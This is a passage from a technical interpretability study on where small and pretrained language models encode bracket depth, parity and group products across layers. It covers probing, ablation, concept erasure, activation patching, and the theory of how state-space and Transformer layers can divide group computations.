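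Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network gave the same result. This probe did slightly better on the third layer of the models trained on the type, scoring 0.969 for the Transformer and 0.852 for Mamba, but it found nothing extra in the models trained on depth. On the third layer of the Transformer trained on two-class depth, it scored 0.525, below the linear probe's 0.560.

The models trained on depth therefore show little sign of storing even the top item of a stack in readable form. This is the most direct evidence that the original bracket results reflected counting.

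Earlier work on images found a similar effect of the training target. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained image classifiers on pictures that varied independently in shape, texture and colour, and changed only which of the three the network was trained to classify. The target feature became easier to decode than in an untrained network, unless it was already perfectly decodable. The other features became harder to decode but stayed above chance. The bracket result is probably starker partly because colour is visible in the input, and a probe could decode it perfectly from some upper layers of an untrained network. The network has to work out the type of a bracket exposed eight or more tokens later, and predicting depth does not require this.

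The experiment also gives a preliminary layer profile for a real stack variable, the top bracket. On the chance-corrected scale, the Transformer trained on the top bracket scores 0.06, 0.46, 0.92 and 1.00 from the first layer to the last. The rise is gradual, as it was on average for the Transformers trained on Parity, whereas depth was readable after one layer. The comparison is rough because the matched set is deliberately difficult. Still, if the first study had used the top bracket instead of depth, its bracket results might have looked much more like those for Parity, leaving less of a contrast to explain.

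Even this profile changes with the training labels. The first group's labels appeared only at the positions that Jiang later probed. In another version, the models had to name the next valid closing bracket at every position where a bracket was open. At any one position, the two tasks are equivalent. Yet the Transformer's second-layer score rose from 0.728 to 0.989, while Mamba's third-layer score rose only from 0.804 to 0.855.

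Yao and colleagues' construction would produce the Transformer's new profile, which is close to chance after one layer and almost perfect after two. Their first layer computes the depth at every position. In the second layer, each position attends to the most recent opening bracket with the same depth, which is the top of the stack. In "([()()()()", the depth after the last token is 2, and the only opening bracket with depth 2 is the square one, since the round brackets inside it have depth 3. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, 2023) and Sharma, Dawes and Raval (*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, 2026) found similar two-step attention patterns in trained two-layer models.

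### Comparing models that learned their tasks equally well

A late profile might also mean that the task was difficult or that the model learned it badly. Jiang therefore compared stack contents with simple counters, using the same architecture, model size, training budget and string length. The counters tracked a running total modulo 2, 3 or 4, and the stack tasks used 2, 3 or 4 types of bracket, so the two tasks in each pair had the same number of possible answers. The table shows the area under Mamba's chance-corrected profile. A larger area again means an earlier reading.

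| Possible answers | Modular counter | Stack contents |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.326 | 0.689 |
| 3 | 0.236 | 0.696 |
| 4 | 0.242 | 0.717 |

Mamba had at least 99.5% accuracy on all six tasks, so neither poor learning nor the number of answers explains the difference. In Mamba, the contents of a stack become readable in earlier layers than a modular count does, which is the opposite of what we would expect if stacks were simply harder to compute.

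The comparison, however, covers only one architecture, because the Transformers did not learn the modular counters well enough to include. The non-commutative groups add little to it, since task accuracy under the same budget reached only 88% on S3 and 77% on S4, the group of 24 rearrangements of four objects. Three pairs of tasks from two families also cannot show which property of the families matters.

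### Predictions fixed before training

The grid suggested a revised rule that separates running updates from stack contents. Jiang tested whether this rule could predict new results. For each of six tests, Jiang wrote down the criterion for success before training the models and did not change it afterwards.

In the most direct test, Jiang assigned each of three new tasks to one side of the contrast, predicted the area under its profile, and required the prediction to hold in both architectures.

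| New task | Prediction | Transformer | Mamba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying in base-4 addition | below 0.50 | 0.941 | 0.996 |
| Three counters modulo 3 | below 0.50 | 0.517 | 0.371 |
| Item just below the top of the stack | above 0.60 | 0.654 | 0.585 |

None of the three predictions passed. Two held in one architecture and narrowly failed in the other. The carry prediction, the most instructive of the three, failed by a wide margin in both.

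The carry in addition is a prefix update, because whether a column carries depends on its digits and on whether the previous column carried. In base 4, if each column adds two random digits, the previous carry matters only when the digits sum to 3, which happens for 4 of the 16 possible pairs. A sum of 4 or more always carries, and a sum of 2 or less never does. A guess based on the current column alone is therefore always right for three quarters of columns and right half the time for the rest, giving 87.5% accuracy overall. Jiang's probe on the current column scored 87.6%.

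Most columns in effect reset the running value, so the answer usually depends on the last column or two. No token in Parity or S3 resets the running value, because every operation in a group is reversible, and so a change to the first token changes every later answer. "Prefix update" covers both kinds of task but does not specify how far back in the string the answer depends. After this result, Jiang dropped the classification of tasks and the claim that it could predict profiles.

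Jiang also tested whether a model trained on a coarse distinction discards a finer one. The strings had four bracket types, grouped into two classes. In models trained on the four types, a probe identified the two classes with at least 99.9% accuracy, as expected. Jiang predicted that in models trained on the two classes, the probe would identify the four types with no more than 30% accuracy at any layer, where chance is 25%. But it reached 59.1% in the Transformer and 50.6% in Mamba. Jiang concluded that coarse training preserves much of the fine distinction.

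That conclusion is stronger than the numbers support. With four equally common types split into two classes, a probe that always identifies the correct class and guesses among its types will name the right type half the time. A model that had learned the coarse task perfectly and kept nothing else would therefore have failed the 30% criterion too. Mamba's 50.6% is almost exactly what the coarse class alone would give, and only the Transformer's extra nine points suggest that a model kept some finer information.

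The third test varied the fraction of positions labelled for training from 2% to 100%, because Jiang suspected that labelling more positions had made the top bracket readable earlier. The chosen measure, the relative depth at which the quantity first becomes readable, was the same at all six fractions, so the planned correlation was undefined. The Transformer's second-layer accuracy stayed between 0.961 and 0.988, while Mamba's third-layer accuracy rose steadily from 0.667 to 0.843 as the fraction increased.

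For the Transformer, labels at a random 2% of positions gave 0.983 in the second layer. Labels only at the positions that Jiang later probed gave 0.728, even though there were far more labels. The choice of labeled positions therefore seems to matter more than their number. This may be because random positions include many easy cases, such as a bracket that has just opened, from which the model can learn a general method. Jiang notes that the interpretation came after the results and needs its own test.

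Two more tests used small hybrid models that mix attention blocks with state-space blocks. Jiang first tested whether readability at a layer depends on that layer's own type or on the model's total number of attention blocks, but neither explanation met its threshold. The type of the probed block made a difference of 0.122, below the required 0.15. Models with the same number of attention blocks in different places differed by as much as 0.486, above the allowed maximum of 0.10.

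Jiang noticed that in these four-layer hybrids, the third layer's score depended on whether the fourth block was attention or state-space. In a confirmatory test with four new seeds, the two groups averaged 0.9995 and 0.647, with no overlap. The fourth block runs after the third layer has produced its hidden state, so it can only influence that state through training, perhaps because the lower layers learn to supply whatever the last block cannot easily compute. But the pattern did not hold in six-layer models, where neither the type of the top block nor the type of the block just above the probed layer predicted the result.

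The remaining test asked whether ablation would affect models trained on contents and models trained on depth differently, and Jiang found no consistent difference.

### The result does not carry over to larger models

Jiang also looked for the effect of the training target in Pythia-1.4B and Mamba-1.4B. Both models encode the top of the stack without any further training. At the same kind of position as in the small models, a probe's accuracy in identifying the exposed bracket peaked at 85.9% at layer 7 of 24 in Pythia and 84.4% at layer 27 of 49 in Mamba. In both models, this peak comes a few layers after the peak for depth. The order fits a computation that finds the depth first and then uses it to find the matching bracket, but the evidence is weak because it comes from two seeds and compares only the best layers.

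When Jiang repeated the change-of-target experiment at this size, the probe for the top bracket had similar scores in Pythia and Mamba. Jiang probed each model when it first reached a fixed task accuracy and again at the end of training. The probe scored 0.844 and 0.856 on the two Pythia checkpoints, and 0.849 and 0.871 on the two Mamba checkpoints. Jiang's first attempt had seemed to show a difference between the architectures, because the probe was near chance in one Pythia run and scored 0.808 in one Mamba run, but those runs also differed in how well the models had learned their task.

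The gap between training targets did not reappear either, and Jiang now limits that claim to the four-layer models. These scores are almost the same as those of the untouched pretrained models. The models may have already learned to match brackets by predicting ordinary text and code, and kept this ability through further training on a narrow task. A small network that starts from random weights has no such ability to keep. If so, the training target affects which quantities a network learns to compute, but a new target does not necessarily remove what the network learned from an earlier one.

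### Steps of computation

None of the explanations that Jiang tested predicts the profile of a new task. The number of successive steps needed to compute a quantity remains a possible explanation. Bracket depth needs one round of averaging, and the Transformer encodes it after one layer. The top of the stack needs the depth and then a search for a matching depth. The Transformer encodes it after two layers when there are labels at every position where a bracket is open.

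Recent work on grammars supports the same conclusion. *Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* (2026) describes Transformers trained on strings from a tree-shaped grammar, where the ideal prediction combines information in stages, one level of the tree at a time. In a three-layer model with a tree of matching depth, a probe on the last token could achieve the best possible loss for stage one after layer one, stage two after layer two, and stage three after layer three.

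The number of steps each computation needs would also explain why Parity and depth are encoded in different layers even though both depend only on counts, if a Transformer needs several layers to work out whether a count is odd or even. It does not explain the recurrent networks' results. A single recurrent layer can compute Parity by flipping one stored value, but only one of Jiang's GRU runs and none of the LSTM runs encoded Parity in the first layer. The number of steps may determine the earliest layer that can encode a quantity, with training determining how much later the quantity appears.

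## Whether the layer that reads best is the layer the model relies on

A layerwise profile shows where a probe can read a quantity, but the model may not use the quantity there. The first version of Jiang's study tested for use with single-direction ablation. Refitting the probe showed why this was a mistake, and the revised version is titled *Refit the Probe* after that check.

### Deleting one direction

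The ablation removes the hidden state's component along the probe's direction w:

h′ = h − (h·w)w.

The model then runs its remaining layers on h′. Since h′·w is 0 for every string, a two-class probe that uses only w gives the same output for all of them.

Researchers usually infer that the model needed a quantity at a layer if deleting the directions the probe reads there sharply lowers the model's accuracy. If accuracy hardly changes, they infer that the model didn't need the quantity at that layer, even if the probe could read it well. They also delete random directions to check whether any deletion would lower accuracy. In Jiang's four-layer models, deleting random directions had almost no effect.

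Both conclusions depend on the ablation having removed the quantity. Jiang tested this by training a new probe on the ablated hidden states. Accuracy on bracket depth was 1.000 both before and after the ablation, and accuracy on Parity was 0.987 before and 0.988 after. New probes recovered the original accuracy in every case Jiang tested, even when the ablation deleted all the directions the first probe used.

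Removing the direction a probe reads can leave the same information elsewhere in the layer. Suppose a hidden state has two coordinates and stores the parity y, coded as +1 or −1, in both, so h = (y, y). A probe with weights w = (1, 0) reads only the first coordinate and is always right. Ablating that direction gives h′ = (0, y), and a new probe can still read y from the second coordinate without error.

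The effect on accuracy depends on which copy the later layers use. If they use the second, accuracy stays the same and parity seems not to matter, even though the answer depends on it entirely. If they use the first, accuracy falls to chance even though the hidden state still contains the parity. Jiang concludes that the size of the drop in accuracy doesn't show whether the model needed the quantity. This is clearly right for small drops. A large drop is still evidence that later layers read something along w, but it doesn't show what would happen if the quantity were gone.

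The model's accuracy can show whether deleting a probe's direction from the last layer removes parity, so no new probe is needed. The model computes its answer from the last hidden state, so removing parity from that state would have to ruin the answer. In the fine-tuned Mamba-130M, a probe predicts parity from the last layer with 97.9% accuracy. Deleting the probe's direction from that layer removes only 0.02% of the model's accuracy above chance, so the deletion must have left parity in place.

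### Deleting until no probe succeeds

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Null It Out* that deleting one direction often doesn't remove all of the information, because several directions can each carry part of it. They proposed iterative nullspace projection, the subspace erasure method that Jiang later adopted. In each round, researchers train a new probe and keep only the part of each hidden state that the probe cannot use (its projection onto the probe's nullspace). They stop when a new probe does no better than guessing.

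In the example with h = (y, y), the first round deletes one coordinate and the second deletes the other, leaving no information about y for a third probe to find. Each round's directions are at right angles to those from earlier rounds, so the deletions combine into one projection that researchers can apply while the model runs. Ravfogel and colleagues tried the method on word vectors that encode gender. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy had fallen from 100% to 49.3%.

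Deleting dozens of directions could harm a model whatever they contain, so *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) compared each erasure with the deletion of an equal number of random directions. It studied BERT, a Transformer language model trained to fill in missing words. When BERT could see the word it had to predict, it was right 94.1% of the time. Erasing the word's part of speech meant deleting 264 directions and lowered accuracy to 61.9%, while deleting the same number of random directions lowered it only to 89.7%.

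Probes could read other information that BERT seemingly did not use. One probe identified the beginnings of phrases with 85.1% accuracy, but erasing that information did not lower BERT's accuracy. Across six linguistic properties, Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between how well a probe could read a property and how much erasing it lowered BERT's accuracy.

Jiang applied the same test to the four-layer models, at the first layer where each quantity is readable. The table gives the loss as a share of accuracy above chance,

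(accuracy before − accuracy after) / (accuracy before − chance),

so 100% means that the model can only guess. The figures after ± are standard deviations over four seeds, and those in brackets are losses from random deletions of the same size.

| Architecture | Parity | S3 | Dyck-2 depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 94.5 ± 5.3% (0.1%) | 96.8 ± 1.0% (3.9%) | 93.2 ± 4.0% (58.6%) |
| Mamba | 46.4 ± 39.6% (0.0%) | 97.4 ± 3.0% (1.0%) | 69.9 ± 16.1% (30.7%) |
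| Mamba-2 | 97.2 ± 3.3% (0.0%) | 98.1 ± 1.1% (2.1%) | 85.0 ± 2.5% (35.4%) |

Parity and S3 have ten results, including those from the two recurrent networks. In nine of them, the loss is between 78% and 98%, while random deletion never causes a loss of more than 3.9%. Mamba on Parity is the exception, and its results vary widely between seeds.

These losses show that the erasure works, but they are weak evidence of which layer the model relies on. Parity and S3 first become readable in the last layer of these models, and removing the answer there has to ruin the output. The smaller loss for Mamba on Parity therefore means that in some runs the erasure left some parity information in a form the output could still use.

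Bracket depth is the more interesting case, because it becomes readable by the third layer at the latest, when the model still has at least one layer left to run. The control is weak, though, because erasing depth completely removes most of the layer's 128 dimensions, and deleting that many random directions already lowers the Transformer's performance by 58.6%. Jiang therefore bases the Dyck comparison on 32 directions.

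### Erasing with fewer directions

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) met the same difficulty when they repeated part of the BERT study in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*. Iterative projection needed 779 deletions to erase the grammatical relations between words. Accuracy in predicting words fell from 94.1% to 8.7%, but the same number of random deletions lowered it further, to 4.7%. The erasure therefore gave no evidence that BERT uses grammatical relations.

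Mean projection gave a clearer result. For each class, it deletes the direction between the average hidden state of that class and the average of all the other classes. Deleting one direction for each of the 41 grammatical relations reduced accuracy to 79.5%, compared with 94.0% after 41 random deletions. The effect was much smaller than iterative projection had suggested, but it was specific to the grammatical information. Earlier, *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) had found that a single mean projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of iterative projection, while disturbing the other information in the word vectors less.

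Mean projection needs fewer deletions because a probe's direction usually differs from the direction between the class averages. A probe gives more weight to less noisy coordinates. Suppose both coordinates contain y plus independent, normally distributed noise, with variance 1 in the first and 4 in the second. The best probe points along (4, 1) and is right 87% of the time. After deleting that direction, a new probe is still right 65% of the time. The averages for y = +1 and y = −1 differ along (1, 1). Deleting this direction leaves only the difference between the two coordinates, where y cancels out, so one deletion removes the parity completely.

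The averages for eleven bracket depths can differ along at most ten directions, so mean projection would delete at most ten of the 128 dimensions in Jiang's models. This should make the comparison with random deletion far more informative.

A related method, LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), also takes into account how the hidden states vary. In the notation of *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026), with h for the hidden state, it computes

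r(h) = h − Σ^(1/2) P Σ^(+1/2) (h − μ),

where μ is the average hidden state and Σ is the covariance matrix. The factor Σ^(+1/2) rescales the hidden states so that they vary equally in every direction they use. P picks out the directions that correlate with the quantity, and Σ^(1/2) undoes the rescaling. For a two-valued quantity, P has at most one direction. As *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) explains, LEACE prevents any linear classifier from predicting the quantity while changing the vectors as little as possible. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* adds that the guarantee covers the data used to fit the method, and not automatically new data.

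Complete erasure was also much harder in the pretrained models, where iterative projection reduced the probe to chance in only 4 of Jiang's 16 runs. The layer-by-layer results for these models therefore come mostly from single-direction ablation, despite its faults.

### Readable layers and fragile layers

Elazar and colleagues had already found that the layer where a probe reads a property best can differ from the layer where the model relies on it most. When BERT could not see the word it had to predict, erasing part-of-speech information hurt its predictions most around layer 3 and at layer 12. A probe could read part of speech accurately only towards the last layers. When BERT could see the word, a probe could read part of speech at every layer, but erasing it hurt predictions most at layer 11.

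Erasing a property in an early layer can have little effect because later layers recompute it. With the word visible to the model, Elazar and colleagues erased part of speech at one layer and trained new probes on the layers above. When the erasure was in one of the first seven layers, these probes scored only 6 to 13 percentage points lower than ordinary probes. When it was in a higher layer, they scored 17 to 46 points lower. So if erasing information at an early layer barely affects the task, that is weak evidence that the model doesn't use the information there.

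Jiang made a similar comparison for bracket depth by deleting the probe's direction at each layer of three fine-tuned language models. The table numbers layers from 1 rather than from 0 as Jiang does, so layer 12 here is Jiang's L11. Losses are again shares of accuracy above chance.

| Model | Layer the probe reads best | Loss there | Most fragile layer | Loss there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 12 of 12 | 18.6 ± 3.9% | 8 | 30.2 ± 19.0% |
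| Pythia-410M | 23 of 24 | 3.8 ± 4.5% | 10 | 21.2 ± 23.0% |
| Mamba-130M | 24 of 24 | 0.7 ± 0.6% | 20 | 46.3 ± 19.9% |

In all three models, the most fragile layer comes before the one the probe reads best. The loss at the most fragile layer is at least 41 times the loss from a random direction at that layer. The separation is clearest in Mamba, where the loss falls from 46.3% to 0.7% over the last few layers while the probe's accuracy rises to 99.0%.

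The evidence from the Pythia models is weaker. In Pythia-160M, the two losses differ by about 12 points, which is only 1.2 times the standard error if we treat the two sets of results as independent. In Pythia-410M, they differ by 17 points, or 1.5 times the standard error. Picking the largest loss from 12 or 24 layers also tends to exaggerate that loss.

Which layer counts as best-read in Pythia-160M also depends partly on the definition. Jiang's other criterion is the first layer within half a percentage point of the best. By that criterion, depth becomes readable between layers 7 and 11, a range that includes layer 8, the most fragile layer.

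The separation also does not appear on the other tasks. For Parity and S3, Pythia-160M's last layer is both the most fragile and the one the probe reads best, and the losses there are only 3.6% and 1.7%. In Mamba-130M, no layer's loss on either task reached three times the loss from a random direction.

Even Mamba's result on bracket depth does not mean that the model relies less on its last layer than on layer 20, because the answer has to pass through the last layer. The small loss there means that deleting one direction leaves most of the information about depth intact. The sweep therefore measures both how much the model depends on depth and how much of the useful information lies along the probe's direction. Depth might lie mostly along a single line in the middle layers, and later layers might then spread it out to give each of the eleven answers its own score. That would produce Mamba's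 pattern, but the experiment does not test it.

Deleting all ten of the probe's directions raised the largest loss to 54.0% in Mamba-130M and 46.4% in Pythia-160M. Deleting ten random directions caused losses of up to 16.3% and 12.9%, respectively. With ten directions, too, the losses are hard to interpret without a random subspace for comparison.

Researchers who study where language models store facts often test a proposed location by editing it and checking that the model's behaviour changes. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) argues that a successful edit does not show that the edit has to be made there, or that no other location would work better. The same caution applies to fragile layers, because a quantity passes through several layers on its way to the output and the model may depend on it in all of them.

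### Copying a hidden state instead

Jiang also used activation patching on Mamba-130M. Each test used two strings with different correct answers at a position in the middle. Jiang copied only the hidden state at that position from the first string's run into the second's.

At layer 23, with one layer still to run, the copied state moved the output 97.5% of the way to the first string's answer on Parity and 98.4% of the way on bracket depth. The hidden state at that one position was almost enough to determine the answer. Yet deleting the probe's direction near the output had almost no effect on either task. These results could both hold if many directions carry the answer, since deleting one would leave the others intact.

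Scores this high are unsurprising so close to the output. At layer 24 the score must be 100%, because the model computes the answer at each position directly from that position's last hidden state. Patching also copies the whole vector, so it cannot show which part of it the model uses.

Copying only part of the vector can mislead. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that such a patch can change the output as expected by activating a pathway the model does not normally use.

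Suppose two coordinates of a hidden state are (y, 0). Later layers ignore the first coordinate and respond to the second, but the second is always 0 on ordinary strings, and the model gets y in another way. We patch along the direction (1, 1), from a string with y = +1 into one with y = −1. This turns (−1, 0) into (0, 1). The second coordinate is no longer 0, so the output can change as if y had changed, although the model normally uses neither coordinate to find y. Copying both coordinates would give (1, 0) and leave the second coordinate at 0. Jiang's patches copied the entire vector, so they avoid this particular error.

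### Three measurement errors

Some of the apparent differences between models in this work came from how Jiang measured them. In the first version of the study, the ablation changed a different vector from the one the probe read. Deleting the probe's direction, w, lowered the pretrained Mamba's performance on bracket depth by less than 5 percentage points at every layer, and Jiang concluded that the model had no fragile layer. When the probe and the ablation used the same vector, the largest loss was 46.3%. This mistake is easy to make with Mamba because its code returns the hidden state in two parts, h = u + v, and an ablation that changes only u leaves the component of v along w in place.

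Ties for the best layer can also create false differences. In every four-layer architecture, probes read bracket depth perfectly at two or more consecutive layers, so tiny variations decide which layer counts as best. For Mamba, this was layer 3 with two seeds and layer 4 with the other two. Deleting the probe's direction reduced performance by 12% to 14% at layer 3 and had no effect at layer 4. Averaging over the four seeds mixes measurements from two layers, which wrongly makes the model look unstable. To avoid this problem, Jiang now uses the first layer within half a point of the best.

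A third problem is that hidden states may barely vary along the probe's direction. A probe can use small but consistent differences, and deleting them changes the hidden states very little. Deleting a random direction may do more damage because the states vary more along it. For Parity in Mamba-130M, deleting the probe's direction did no more damage than deleting a random one at 22 of 24 layers. The largest loss was 0.2% for the probe's directions and 2.4% for random ones. Parity is hard to read at most of these layers, so a small loss is unsurprising, but low variance could explain why deleting random directions did more damage. To address this, Jiang's first version also compared each probe direction with random directions along which the states varied about as much.

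### What linear erasure can miss

Iterative projection, mean projection and LEACE are designed to stop linear classifiers from recovering a feature, but a neural network may still recover it. After Ravfogel and colleagues erased gender from word vectors, a small nonlinear network still identified it with 85.0% accuracy. The first layer of Jiang's four-layer Mamba encodes some information about bracket depth nonlinearly, so linear erasure could underestimate how much an early layer matters.

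Newer methods try to remove nonlinear information as well. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) uses a projection with an adjustable number of dimensions, and keeping fewer dimensions makes the erased information harder to recover. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) trains a representation that is independent of the chosen quantity but can be combined with it to reconstruct the original vector. The paper also derives guarantees against nonlinear classifiers.

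Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, question erasure more broadly. They changed BERT's encoding of whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, then checked the result with separately trained probes. They scored each method on how completely it made the intended change and how well it preserved another property. In the last layer, iterative projection scored 0.33 for completeness and 0.78 for preservation. A method that used the same classifiers to swap singular and plural scored 1.00 and 0.72.

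Canby and colleagues suggest that erasure scores badly because no real sentence corresponds to the hidden state it produces. Every English subject is singular or plural, and every bracket string has a depth. Some of the damage from erasure may therefore come from giving later layers a hidden state unlike any that occurred in training. Random deletion only partly controls for this, since it may produce a different kind of unfamiliar state.

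A stricter test changes the quantity from one valid value to another and checks whether the answer changes accordingly. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, tried this with carries in addition in the language model Olmo-3-7B. Linear probes could read the carries at every layer. Dalton then chose pairs of problems in which switching a carry should change exactly one digit of the answer.

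Moving the hidden states along the probes' directions did not control the carry correctly. Dalton also trained a method to find which part of the hidden state to swap between problems. On 64 test pairs, swapping that part produced the expected answer 1.6% of the time in a version of the model trained on example responses, and 12.5% of the time after further training that included reinforcement learning. Copying the complete hidden states of eight tokens at one layer never produced the expected answer. Dalton notes that the model may spread the computation across many places or encode the carry nonlinearly, but the experiments may also have changed the wrong layers or positions.

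## How a group product can be divided among layers

Theory suggests two ways a network could divide a group product among its layers. It could split the group into simpler pieces and track one piece in each layer, or it could split the string into stretches and combine neighbouring stretches in each layer. Both methods give the right product, but the layers before the final result hold different quantities, so researchers need a guess about what a layer holds before they erase or swap part of its hidden state.

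### Splitting the group into pieces

The six rearrangements in S3 fall into two classes of three, even and odd. Two rearrangements from the same class compose to an even one, and two from different classes compose to an odd one, so we can compose the classes without knowing which members we have. Such classes are called cosets of a subgroup. When the cosets compose consistently, they form a smaller group called a quotient, and the subgroup is called normal. Here the normal subgroup is the even class, which contains the three rotations (counting the one that does nothing), and the quotient is the two-element group used in Parity.

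A subnormal series repeats the split through a chain of subgroups, from the whole group down to the operation that does nothing, with each subgroup normal in the one before it. The quotients between neighbours in the chain are its factors. For S3, the chain goes from S3 to the three rotations to the do-nothing operation, so the factors have two and three elements, and both are commutative. A group with a series whose factors are all commutative is solvable. S4 is also solvable, but it needs three steps, with factors of two, three and four elements.

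Shakerinava and colleagues proved that a stack of k diagonal state-space layers can track a group on strings of any length exactly when the group has a subnormal series of length k with commutative factors. In a diagonal layer, each coordinate of the memory has its own multiplier and never mixes with the others during an update. The theorem covers layers whose multipliers are complex numbers that depend on the current token, with every number stored to a fixed precision. Under these conditions, parity needs one layer, S3 needs two and S4 needs three.

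### S3 in two layers

The same paper constructs the two-layer machine for S3. Layer 1 stores a sign that starts at +1. A swap multiplies it by −1 and a rotation leaves it unchanged, so the sign gives the parity of the rearrangement. Layer 2 stores an angle that starts at 0°. A swap leaves the angle unchanged, while a rotation adds 120° if the sign is +1 and subtracts 120° if it is −1. The direction has to reverse because rotating after a swap has the same effect as rotating the other way before the swap.

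To recover the arrangement, we rotate ABC one place for every 120° and then swap the first two objects if the sign is −1. The table shows the machine processing the sequence swap, rotate, rotate, swap.

| Token | Layer 1: sign | Layer 2: angle | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | +1 | 0° | ABC |
| swap | −1 | 0° | BAC |
| rotate | −1 | 240° | CBA |
| rotate | −1 | 120° | ACB |
| swap | +1 | 120° | CAB |

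The string swap, swap, rotate, rotate has the same tokens, but both rotations come while the sign is +1, so the angle ends at 240°, which gives BCA. The updates within each layer commute, since one layer only multiplies signs and the other only adds angles. Order still matters because the sign at the time of each rotation sets its direction.

A Transformer could divide the work in the same way. Once layer 1 has computed the sign at each position, layer 2 can add up the rotations so far, counting each one under a negative sign as −1. Its small network can then reduce the total modulo 3. In the string above, the total is −2, which is 1 modulo 3, or one rotation.

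### Counters and resets

This construction is a special case of a theorem that Krohn and Rhodes published in 1965. They proved that any system with finitely many states, whose next state depends only on the current state and the token, can be rebuilt as a cascade of simple groups and resets. Each component's update can depend on the components before it. A reset is a small memory that some tokens overwrite and others leave unchanged.

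Liu and colleagues used the theorem to show that a Transformer can track any solvable system with a number of layers that depends on the number of states but not on the length of the string. The components are counters modulo some number and resettable memories, and one Transformer layer can simulate either. A single layer is enough for Parity because attention can count the 1s and the small network, if wide enough to cover every possible count, can convert the count to odd or even. Jiang's four-layer Transformers still took until the last layer, so the number of steps Parity requires in principle cannot explain its late profile.

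The decomposition separates two kinds of prefix update that Jiang grouped together. In base-4 addition, each column sets the carry, clears it or leaves it alone, so the carry is purely a reset memory. Parity and S3 are groups, which contain no resets. Shakerinava and colleagues recount earlier proofs that a standard Mamba layer can simulate a reset memory but that no stack of such layers can track Parity at every length, because the layers' multipliers are never negative. In Jiang's Mamba, the carry became readable very early and Parity late, as this difference would suggest. However, one reset task is too few to establish the rule, and the proofs concern strings of any length, while Jiang trained on strings of 40 tokens.

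### Why a diagonal layer cannot keep order

In a diagonal layer, one coordinate m of the memory follows the rule

m_t = λ(x_t) m_(t−1) + b(x_t),

where λ and b are complex numbers set by the token. If b is always 0, two tokens x and y multiply the memory by λ(x)λ(y) in either order, so the updates commute. With b included, order can matter. Halving 4 and then adding 1 gives 3, while adding 1 first and then halving gives 2.5.

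Shakerinava and colleagues showed that updates of this kind do not help to track a group over strings of arbitrary length. If a token shrinks the coordinate, for example by halving it, repeating the token pulls the coordinate toward a fixed point until the stored digits no longer depend on the starting value. But repeating any operation in a finite group enough times restores the earlier state, so the correct output still depends on information that the coordinate has lost. Repeating a token that stretches the coordinate, or shifts it by a constant, eventually pushes it past the largest number the machine can store.

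The only useful updates left are rotations of the complex plane, in which λ has size 1. If two tokens rotate the plane about different centres c₁ and c₂, then rotating about c₁ and back by the same angle about c₂ moves every point by (1 − λ*)(c₂ − c₁), where λ* is the multiplier of the second rotation. Repeating this pair of rotations also drives the memory out of range. All the rotations must therefore share a centre, so they commute.

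With more layers, the centre and direction of a rotation can depend on the states of the layers below. This is how the second layer of the S3 machine responds to the order of its inputs even though its own updates all commute.

### Why A5 does not split

We can see what a commutative first layer misses by carrying out two operations and then undoing them in the same order. In S3, we can swap, rotate, undo the swap and undo the rotation, which takes ABC to BAC, CBA, BCA and finally CAB. A layer whose updates commute would return to its starting value. The operations produced this way, together with their products, form the commutator subgroup. For S3, this subgroup consists of the three rotations, which the second layer tracks. Rotations commute with one another, so a second round, using only rotations, leaves just the do-nothing operation. The number of rounds needed to reach that point is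 the group's derived length, which is 1 for Parity, 2 for S3 and 3 for S4.

The commutator subgroup of A5, the group of 60 even rearrangements of five objects, is A5 itself. If we cycle objects 1, 2 and 3, then cycle 3, 4 and 5, then undo the first cycle and then the second, the result is a cycle of 2, 3 and 5. Relabelling the objects gives every cycle of three in the same way, and products of these cycles give all of A5. The only commutative quotient of A5 therefore has a single element, so a commutative first layer can hold no information about the product, and the whole problem would remain for the second layer.

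*Symmetry in Time* (Shikder, Dey and colleagues, 2026) proves the corresponding result for layers over any commutative number system. A stack of L such layers can track a finite group exactly when the group is solvable with derived length at most L. The proof assumes that every layer below the top has finitely many reachable states, which in the earlier theorem follows from finite precision. *Yggdrasil* (2026) gives a separate proof that the number of diagonal layers limits the derived length.

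The limit applies only to layers whose updates commute. Shikder and colleagues also trained a layer that multiplies by quaternions, four-part numbers whose products depend on order. A single quaternion channel learned A5 from strings of 3 to 40 tokens and scored 100% on strings of 256 to 1,000. *Structured Sparse Transition Matrices to Enable State Tracking in State-Space Models* (Terzić, Menet and colleagues, 2025) uses update matrices with one nonzero entry in each column. One such layer can track any system with N states using a memory of N numbers, and its computation grows with memory size no faster than a diagonal layer's. The earliest layer that can hold a product therefore depends on the kind of layer as well as on the group.

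### What training finds

Even if a theorem shows that a network can represent a solution, training may not find it. Shakerinava and colleagues trained diagonal models on strings of up to 60 tokens, then looked for the longest strings of at least 100 tokens on which accuracy stayed above 90%. They tried 27 combinations of memory size, learning rate and schedule, with three seeds each, and reported the best result.

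One layer with complex multipliers learned all six commutative groups in the study and kept working on sequences longer than 100 tokens. Two layers are enough in theory for S3 and A4 (the group of 12 even rearrangements of four objects), but the two-layer models never passed the test on either group. A plain one-layer recurrent network worked on sequences of up to 1,000 tokens for both.

Some setting of these models' weights does solve S3. When training started close enough to the two-layer machine, the model learned the task and generalized to strings at least four times as long as those in training. Training from a random start did not get near this solution.

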